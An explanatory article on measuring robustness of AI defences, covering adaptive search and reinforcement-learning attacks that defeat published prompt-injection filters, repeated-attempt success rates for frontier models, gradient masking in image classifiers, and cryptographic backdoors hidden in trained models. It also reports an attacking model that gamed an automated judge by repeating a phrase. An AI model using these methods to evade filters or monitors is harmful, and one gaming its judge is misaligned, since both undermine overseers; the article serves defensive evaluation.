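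Many services now return only text. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* that text answers alone can give an attacker a usable signal for comparing two inputs.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues argue that those developers had used weak attacks, either a fixed list of old attack texts or a general search method that used little computing power and wasn't adapted to the defence.

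The paper defines one white-box and two black-box levels of access. A black-box attacker "with logits" receives a numerical score for every possible class or token, while a "generation only" attacker sees only the final text or label.

Several of the attacks needed more than the model's text output because they optimised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under the model, which has to be calculated from log-probabilities. In the tests of filters, the attacker also received the filter's confidence score. Those success rates show that the defences fail against an attacker with this extra information, but an outsider who sees only text might do worse.

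The attacks belong to four families. Gradient attacks adapt the methods used on images. In reinforcement-learning attacks, the researchers train an attacking language model by rewarding it for inputs that come closer to success. In search attacks, one language model proposes variations on earlier attempts, another rates the results, and the search keeps the best attempts. In human red-teaming, people try to break the system themselves. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work.

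The defences also fall into four groups:

- Prompting defences change the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request at the end, and RPO adds wording optimised to block harmful requests.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) teach the model to resist examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) are separate classifiers that flag suspicious text.
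- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel checks whether the input distracts a model from a hidden test task. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for actions that occur both times.

The table shows the seven defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked by search on AgentDojo with several models. "Fixed attack" is a standard attack text that comes with AgentDojo. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro still completed.

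| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
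| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The other five defences did no better. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and in every case tested against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that the fixed attack succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a test of a useless defence on that model with that attack would have shown perfect protection. PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even this much resistance at an acceptable false positive rate.

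Knowing how the defence works helps the attacker, even without more access. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. MELON's partial success against the first attacker therefore depends on the attacker not knowing a design that its developers have published.

The summary figure, above 90% for most defences, doesn't hold for GPT-5 Mini, where no search exceeded 81%. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would raise these rates, but they didn't test this. They also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack is bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Those defences work for a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce what the agent can do.

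### Why they didn't limit computing power

Nasr and colleagues assume, as security researchers usually do, that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. They accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if that amount is beyond what current technology can deliver. A defence doesn't meet this standard if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

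A provider that charges for queries and suspends accounts also needs to know how much an attack costs. The experiments give a rough idea, since the search stopped after at most 800 queries per scenario and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. In the scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. Even at ten cents per query to an agent, 110 queries would cost only $11, though the attacker would also have to pay for the language models that run the search.

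### What the human testers added

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, which an attacker who writes a malicious web page normally can't do. They didn't know whether a defence was active. Shorter attacks scored higher, so participants had a reason to keep improving an attack that already worked.

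At least one human participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search attack attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because up to about 500 people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Human testing seems most valuable for the variety of ideas that a crowd brings, so a company that hires one or two testers may not get the same benefit.

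The share of individual submissions that succeeded was much lower. For some combinations of model and defence, the published rate is 0.0%. If participants did beat every challenge, these rates must have been rounded down, which means fewer than one submission in 2,000 worked. In other cases, the defended system had the higher rate. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without PromptGuard and 23.8% of the time with it. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to fool, so the difference probably comes from who took part and which attacks they had already practised.

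### Mistakes by automated judges

A test with thousands of attempts needs an automated judge, often another language model. Nasr and colleagues warn that such judges have the same weaknesses as the systems under test. An attack that optimises a judge's score may fool the judge instead of the target. In their tests of StruQ, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without showing anything useful about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

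AgentDojo's program also made mistakes in the competition, and human judges ruled on submissions that participants appealed. Appeals mostly correct cases where a successful submission was marked as a failure, since participants have no reason to contest a false success.

Even an accurate judge can overstate an attack's success rate when successes are rare. Suppose an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge wrongly reports success for 1% of the failures. The judge would then report about 11 successes, of which ten are false. Checking those 11 by hand would remove the false ones, but it wouldn't find any successes the judge had missed.

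The competition's scoring used a stricter definition of success than the main results do. To score, participants had to make the agent complete both the attacker's task and the user's, so that the user would be less likely to notice anything wrong. The main results count every case in which the agent completed the attacker's task, as do the results for the automated attacks.

### Success over repeated attempts

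A success rate per attempt means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.1%, the probability of at least one success is about 1% after ten attempts, 10% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. A developer could truthfully describe the same system as 99.9% robust per attempt or as more likely than not to fail within 1,000 attempts.

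Real attempts aren't independent, mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the attacker has a 1% chance per attempt in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the rest. The average is still 0.1%, but at least one of 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario will succeed only about 10% of the time.

Measurements on deployed models show this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, and VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from Anthropic's 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.

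| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% | Anthropic |

The formula therefore overestimates the risk from many attempts, and the error grows with their number. It can also underestimate the risk when the attacker learns from failures. In Nasr and colleagues' attack on Data Sentinel, the first attempts all failed, but a few later ones partly worked, and the attacking model quickly improved on them. Reliably measuring the success rate after 200 attempts requires making all 200.

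Successful attempts can also be near-copies of each other. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a comparison of two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on a small model. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. Researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tried new attacks on 40 tasks that simple attacks had already broken. At worst, the model trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other failed on 11. The researchers think the tools tend to reuse one trick in different words, so the larger collection contained more copies but not more kinds of attack. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

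### Prompt-injection results from 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives the number of attempts and shows most results with and without safeguards. Anthropic itself ran all four tests in the table, though outside organisations built some of them. The figures are for the model with extended reasoning. "Scenarios" counts the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test | Built by | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
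|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark | Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and model developers | Up to 15 | 2.0% within 15 attempts | Not reported |
| Coding | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's attack tool | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's attack tool | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
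| Browser use | Anthropic, with attacks by professional testers | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0%, 0 of 129 |

The successes are concentrated in a minority of scenarios. In the coding test, 0.56% of 8,000 attempts is about 45 successes, and these came from 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one success. All of the roughly 15 successes in the computer-use test came from a single scenario, so a user whose work resembles that scenario faces a much higher risk than the 0.54% average suggests.

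Opus 5 did far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which failed in 7.03% of coding attempts. But Gray Swan's tool had optimised its coding attacks on earlier models before Anthropic used them on Opus 5, so the result partly measures how well those attacks transfer to a new model. If Opus 4.8 was among the earlier models, some of the improvement may come from the attacks being better suited to Opus 4.8. The Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which the UK AI Security Institute helped build, also uses a fixed set of 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security.

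The zero failure rate for browser use is encouraging, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls it a big deal. If the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of real use, zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, but they probably aren't a fair sample of what a determined attacker would try. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm hired by Anthropic tested the automatic safety check in Anthropic's coding product on 72 scenarios, with ten attempts each, and measured a 0.00% attack success rate. It also reports that a researcher's targeted attack then succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

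Anthropic considers its adaptive tests harsher than real conditions, because real attackers usually don't know the target deployment and they risk being detected with each attempt. That is true of an attacker who has to guess how a company has set up its own agent. But anyone can buy a commercial browser agent and practise on their own account, like the attacker who tests pictures through the moderation API.

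Comparisons between developers are harder. On the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, Anthropic measured attack success rates within 15 attempts of 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested its own models without safeguards and the others through their public endpoints, which may include safeguards, so the gap between its models and the others could be larger than it looks. But a developer may also have trained its own models with a test like this in mind. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that they differ in what they report, which makes quick comparisons unreliable.

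More recent figures have the same problem. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says that OpenAI reported scores for GPT-6 Sol in October of 97.13% for resisting instructions in outside content and 99.99% for resisting direct injection. If 97.13% is the chance of resisting a single attempt and attempts are independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 tries.

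Gray Swan also publishes its own results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the success rate within 15 attacks was 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts the rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%. Gray Swan says it funds these public evaluations itself, although it developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, and Anthropic uses its attack tool. Nvidia's model came last, so there's no sign that the partnership helped it.

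Low attack success rates on established tests are becoming less informative. OpenAI says in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models have saturated the common robustness evaluations, and it has trained a separate model to find new attacks. Anthropic has stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark because several generations of its models had scored at or near the maximum.

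## Designing a robustness evaluation around query access

A low attack success rate can mean that the model is robust, that the attack was weak, or that the threat model excluded the attacks that would have worked. To tell these apart, a tester has to specify the threat model first and then try hard to find attacks that succeed within it. The guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that a robustness claim without a threat model often can't be falsified, because whoever made the claim can dismiss any successful attack as outside the threat model they had in mind.

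### Writing down the claim

Suppose the moderation company wants to tell its customers how well its API withstands someone who wants to post a violent picture. It has to settle at least six things:

| Decision | Choice for the moderation API |
|---|---|
| Violation | The API blocked the original picture, passes the altered one as "acceptable", and reviewers still see violence in it |
| Permitted changes | Up to 8 levels out of 255 for each colour value |
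| Feedback | All four scores, rounded to two decimals |
| Query budget | 10,000 queries per picture |
| Attacker's data | Any public pictures and models, but none of the company's training pictures |
| System boundary | The model and the resizing step before it, without rate limits or query monitoring |

Each choice narrows the robustness claim. Cropping the image falls outside this threat model, so a good result gives no assurance against it. Carlini and colleagues would not count a successful cropping attack as breaking the claim, but they would still consider it useful to know about.

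They also recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. The company may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it can easily replace the secret and attackers can't extract it by sending queries. New randomness for each query qualifies, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find the vector by comparing the outputs with the expected ones.

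### Choosing and checking the attacks

Existing attacks with their default settings are a poor test of a new defence, because their developers tuned them on older defences. An adaptive tester asks why each attack might fail on this system and changes the attack to address that. The moderation API rounds its scores to two decimals, so the small changes that NES makes would often leave the returned scores the same, and the tester should try larger ones. The API also shrinks each picture, so the tester should design changes that survive shrinking.

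The attacks should also differ from each other. Carlini and colleagues advise against running several nearly identical gradient attacks and recommend including a transfer attack, an attack that uses no gradients, and one that uses only the model's predicted labels. To check that an attack has run long enough, the tester can double the number of steps and see whether it succeeds more often.

The attack used in an evaluation can also contain bugs. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) had to correct an earlier version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Their original attack ran in several stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of the original picture. The total change could therefore grow with every stage, and it reached ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found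 the mistake. For the corrected attack, the researchers saved the altered pictures to disk and used a separate program to test them against the original defence, a precaution any tester can take with little effort.

### Reading success against the number of queries

Here are invented results for the moderation API. The tester attacked 200 violent pictures that the API had blocked, and reviewers confirmed that the altered versions still showed violence. Each figure is the share of pictures that passed within the given number of queries.

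| Attack | 1 query | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from public models | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Square Attack | 0% | 5% | 30% | 58% |
| Label-only attack | 0% | 0% | 8% | 36% |
| Transfer first, then Square Attack | 18% | 22% | 43% | 64% |
| At least one of these attacks | 18% | 22% | 45% | 68% |

The first column matters most when the attacker can use any of several pictures. If each picture has an 18% chance of passing on its first submission and the chances are independent, an attacker with ten pictures has an 86% chance of getting at least one through without triggering any query monitoring.

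After 1,000 queries, the combined attack in the fourth row has failed on 57% of the pictures. An attacker who needs a particular one of those has to keep searching, and another 9,000 queries, costing up to $9 per picture, succeed on a little over a third of them. An attacker who can use a different picture would do better to start on a new one, which has a 43% chance of passing for at most $1.

The success rates are also still rising at 10,000 queries, so 64% isn't the attack's maximum. The tester should either extend the budget or say that the result holds only for attackers who spend $10 or less. With 200 pictures, the sampling error is about 7 percentage points either way.

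The last row counts a picture as broken if any attack broke it, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. Its figure is higher than those in the other rows because different attacks succeed on different pictures. But an attacker doesn't know in advance which attack will work. Running the combined attack and then the label-only attack could take about 20,000 queries per picture, so 68% is higher than the success rate an attacker would get with a single budget of 10,000.

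The company should publish its error rates on ordinary pictures next to this table, because an API that blocked every picture would have an attack success rate of zero but would also block every legitimate picture.

### Why testers use white-box attacks

Suppose the tester also attacks the same 200 pictures with full access to the model's parameters. It may seem unfair to hold the API to this standard when real attackers have only queries. But query attacks keep improving, and a result for today's best one may soon be out of date. A white-box attack tries to estimate something more lasting, the share of pictures that any permitted change could get through. Call this share *V*\*. If query attacks break a share *V*_q of the pictures and the white-box attack breaks *V*_w, then

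*V*_q ≤ *V*\* and *V*_w ≤ *V*\*

A full-knowledge attacker who always found the best permitted change would reach *V*\*, and no attacker limited to queries could do better. This is why Carlini and colleagues write that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse. White-box tests also take less computation, since the tester can compute a gradient directly instead of estimating it from hundreds of thousands of queries. They also still apply if someone steals the parameters.

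However, the inequalities don't imply that *V*_q is below *V*_w. The white-box result is an upper limit for query attackers only if the tester's attack comes close to *V*\*. The test must also permit the same inputs as the real attack, because a test of small pixel changes sets no limit on an attacker who crops. It must also run on the same system, because a tester who feeds pictures straight into the model, already at its input size, can't find errors that the API's resizing step introduces.

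Suppose the white-box attack breaks 122 of the 200 pictures (61%) and the query attacks break 136. The query attacks did better with less information, so the white-box attack must have missed some pictures that can be broken. If the query attacks failed on 12 of the pictures the white-box attack broke, the attacks together broke 148, and *V*\* is at least 74%. A company that ran only the white-box test and reported 61% as an upper limit would be wrong by at least 13 percentage points.

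### Gradient masking

The usual reason for such a result is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients stop being useful to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all of which were said to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

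"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identifies three ways a defence can deprive an attacker of useful gradients. Some defences include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. Others use randomness, so a gradient computed for one query may point the wrong way for the next. A third group uses such a long computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large on its way back to the input.

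Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, is an example of the first cause. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes to the pixel leave this row the same, so an attacker can't follow a gradient through it. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own white-box attack, with *ε* = 0.031. But adversarial images made using a different model reduced the accuracy to 67%, which should have been a warning that the white-box attack was too weak.

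Athalye and colleagues then ran the encoded model as normal, but computed the gradient as if each one or zero varied smoothly with the input. Accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%, so adding the encoding made the model less robust.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masking that a tester can look for:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
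- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger perturbation budget doesn't lead to more successes.

The third sign is easy to check, because an attacker who can set every pixel to any value can turn each picture into the same grey square, and no classifier can then do better than guess. Yet in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in vote counting, one gradient attack with no effective limit on pixel changes left a classifier at 16% accuracy, where the researchers expected zero. They attributed this to gradient masking and then developed a better attack.

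Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine more recent defences against black-box attackers. Their adaptive attacker had between 1% and 100% of the defence's training data, relabelled it by querying the defended model, and trained a substitute model on the result. Seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% compared with no defence.

Mahmood and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness doesn't automatically mean black-box robustness. This is compatible with what Carlini and colleagues say because the two groups use "robustness" differently. Carlini and colleagues mean that no permitted change to the input works, while Mahmood and colleagues mean that the white-box attacks someone tried didn't work. A tester therefore needs both white-box and black-box attacks. The strongest attackers in *Beware the Black-Box* had far more of the training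 data than a customer of the moderation company would, so its results may overstate the danger from an ordinary account holder.

### AutoAttack and its limits

Many researchers now test image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined three white-box attacks with Square Attack, which is allowed 5,000 queries per image. Croce and Hein included Square Attack because gradient masking doesn't hinder it. AutoAttack counts the classifier as fooled on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

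Two of the white-box attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One follows the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when the model is extremely confident. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(*z*_y − max *z*ᵢ) / (*z*₍₁₎ − *z*₍₃₎), with the maximum over all classes *i* other than *y*

Here *z*_y is the model's raw score for the correct class, before it converts the scores to confidences, and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest raw scores. Multiplying all the raw scores by 1,000 raises the model's confidence to nearly 1 but doesn't change its labels. The DLR loss doesn't change either, because the factor cancels. The remaining attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label.

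The table shows the accuracy that each attack left on four models, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all (CIFAR-10) | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Modified training loss (CIFAR-10) | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
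| Jacobian regularisation (CIFAR-10) | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Adversarial training (MNIST) | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |

On the first model, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, FAB had no effect and Square Attack beat all three white-box attacks. On the third model, Square Attack was the weakest of the four. A tester who chose one attack in advance could have badly overestimated the robustness of either model. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the developers had reported for 48 of the 49 models in Croce and Hein's main comparison, and more than 30 percentage points lower for eight of them.

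AutoAttack isn't adaptive, though, and a defence can still mislead it. The defence that Zhang and colleagues examined blurs and adds noise to each picture at several resolutions, then combines predictions from several layers of the network. AutoAttack left it with 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as its developers reported. The researchers then added one improvement at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy left on CIFAR-10 |
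|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Prepared on a copy that simply averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| Gradients also averaged over the defence's randomness | 27.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

None of these techniques was new. The researchers also showed that a simple test could have revealed the problem earlier. They retrained the model's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original evaluation's attack on it. The attack found one of these examples only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence that the defence was robust.

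Randomness can also disable the check that Square Attack provides. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), researchers deliberately combined models with masked gradients into ensembles that choose among them at random. One such ensemble kept about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, whose version for randomised models contains only gradient attacks. The researchers attributed this to masking and don't claim that the ensemble is robust. Black-box attacks that worked on the single models failed on the ensembles. For random defences, Carlini and colleagues suggest testing the attack with the randomness fixed first, since an attack that fails even then is probably broken.

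A label-only attack is worth running alongside AutoAttack. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports that one such attack, RayS, was stronger than AutoAttack against the SODEF defence.

### What published attacks leave untested

Even a careful tester can only adapt attacks that exist. Suya and colleagues collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by the attacker's access, feedback and data. They found no published attack for 12 of the 24 combinations in their table. Only one attack, the partial-information attack by Ilyas and colleagues, was designed for top-k scores, although many commercial services return them. Resisting all known attacks in this setting is therefore weak evidence that a service is robust.

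Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack into a top-k attack as a first attempt to fill this gap. With up to 100,000 queries per targeted attack, it clearly outperformed its predecessor but usually did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label. A tester of the moderation API should therefore run attacks designed for less feedback as well as those designed for the feedback the API actually returns.

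Comparisons between attacks can also be unfair. ODS-RGF used substitute models but was compared with a Square Attack that had none. When Suya and colleagues gave a simple hybrid attack the same substitutes, it easily beat ODS-RGF. A provider that had tested its model only with ODS-RGF, believing it to be the best attack available, would have greatly overestimated the number of queries an attacker needs.

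Transfer attacks have a similar problem with time. Researchers usually compare them after a fixed number of steps, often 10 for untargeted attacks, but a step takes much longer in some attacks than in others. Suya and colleagues instead gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of images. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after 100 steps, but it was almost twice as fast and did better when both had the same amount of time. Its targeted success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough.

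Running an attack for more steps can make it less successful. Against an adversarially trained target, one attack's success rate peaked after about ten steps and then fell, even though the attack kept improving on the attacker's own substitute models. An attacker can't see this peak without querying the target. To model an attacker who gets only one submission, the tester should therefore fix the stopping rule beforehand rather than use results from the target to pick each attack's best step.

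Easy tests also hide differences between attacks. With a large perturbation budget, nearly every transfer attack that Suya and colleagues tried succeeded against ordinary models. Against an adversarially trained model, the success rates of the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points.

### How realistic the attacker should be

Researchers disagree about whether these tests represent the attackers who matter. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most papers on defences study an abstract game not tied to any specific security problem. Real attackers seldom have to start from a particular picture and change it imperceptibly. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Someone who wants to get a violent picture onto the photo-sharing site can choose any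 violent picture, crop it or add a border.

The economic argument that Apruzzese and colleagues draw from their phishing study also implies that a test should measure an attacker's total effort.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that reviewers have held back defences by expecting them to be almost perfect against an attacker with unlimited access to an isolated model, while accepting attacks that rely on implausible assumptions. All 31 evasion defences in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public software library, either filter the model's inputs or change the model. None uses other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring.

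Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a published attack on a hospital system that looks for staff who open patient records without a good reason. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, hides one improper request among others. When the attacker knew the complete access logs, the attack concealed the improper request 77% of the time and the covering requests 100% of the time. When the attacker knew 30% of the logs, those rates were 70% and 25%. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that 30% means about 24,700 requests a week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of only 140. This probably exaggerates the gap, since one patient can involve several requests and staff also see what their colleagues do. But the attacker would need to know about 177 times as much as one doctor learns from their own patients, and it's hard to see how they could learn that much unnoticed.

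Athalye and colleagues, by contrast, write that "It is not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially". They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of an attack but not 1,000. They accept that limits on pixel changes don't match real threats well, but reply that a model that fails even under these limits will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom, so the test can still expose a weak model.

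The sentence about computational power doesn't rule out a query budget, although Eykholt and colleagues quote it as an example of what they oppose. Athalye and colleagues were testing defences against attackers who have the model and run the whole attack on their own computers, where no defender can see or stop them. An API query goes through the provider's server, which can charge for it, record it or refuse it. Athalye and colleagues also list query access, and the kind of output it gives, among the things a threat model should specify. A query limit is therefore reasonable if the provider can enforce it, but a limit on the attacker's own computing is not. For example, a provider that allows 1,000 queries per account can't assume that the attacker will spend only an hour training a substitute model on the answers.

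The realists are right that a claim about the whole system calls for a test of the whole system, but monitoring and account limits must then face adaptive attacks too. Eykholt and colleagues propose detecting the unusual queries that attackers send while preparing an attack, and report that simple methods stop existing attacks. Earlier defences of this kind also stopped existing attacks, until Feng and colleagues adapted the attacks to evade them. The moderation company could reasonably publish two tables of results, one for the model alone and one for the full service, as long as the attackers in the full-service test know about the monitoring.

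### When the tester has only queries

An outside auditor may have no more access than a customer. Suppose the auditor sends the API 3,000 violent pictures chosen at random from a site's uploads, and the API blocks them all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the API passes no more than about one in 1,000 such pictures.

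This is useful for ordinary uploads, but it doesn't measure the worst case, because an attacker doesn't choose pictures at random. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. At the moderation company's prices, the auditor would need about $3 million worth of queries to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion. Even then, an attacker might find a failing picture in an afternoon by using the scores to guide the search.

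The auditor can use the same search attacks as the attacker. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable, but a failed one may only mean that the search was too weak. For some models, no practical search with queries could succeed. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how a dishonest company that trains a model for a client could hide a backdoor in it using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model treats part of each input as a message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it behaves like the original.

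Finding an input on which the two models differ would mean forging a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no one with realistic computing power can do this through queries, even if they can compare the model with the original. The company has the key, so it can add a valid signature to any input by changing the input slightly. This result assumes that the attacker is the company that trained the model, so someone who only has an account can't use the method. The backdoor is also hidden only from people who are limited to queries, since an auditor who could read the model might notice the part that checks signatures.

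Goldwasser and colleagues construct a second backdoor that stays hidden even from an auditor who sees the full model and its training data. It applies to certain simple models that use random features, and it relies on a different cryptographic assumption. Full access therefore doesn't guarantee detection either, though nobody has proved this for the large networks that companies use.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than query access. With the parameters, they can run stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its answers, and fine-tune it to see what it can do. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about the training data, the code, the deployment and the developer's own test results. An auditor of the moderation API could use this to learn whether the company retrains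 on customers' pictures, which queries alone would not reliably reveal. Developers worry that auditors could leak their models, and the paper discusses technical, physical and legal safeguards against this. It also recommends that every audit state what access the auditors had, since readers can't interpret the result without knowing this.

Access still differed between models in 2026, even within a single comparison. In its prompt-injection tests, Anthropic had only an ordinary customer's access to its competitors' models, so it couldn't tell how much of the resistance came from each model and how much from any filters around it.
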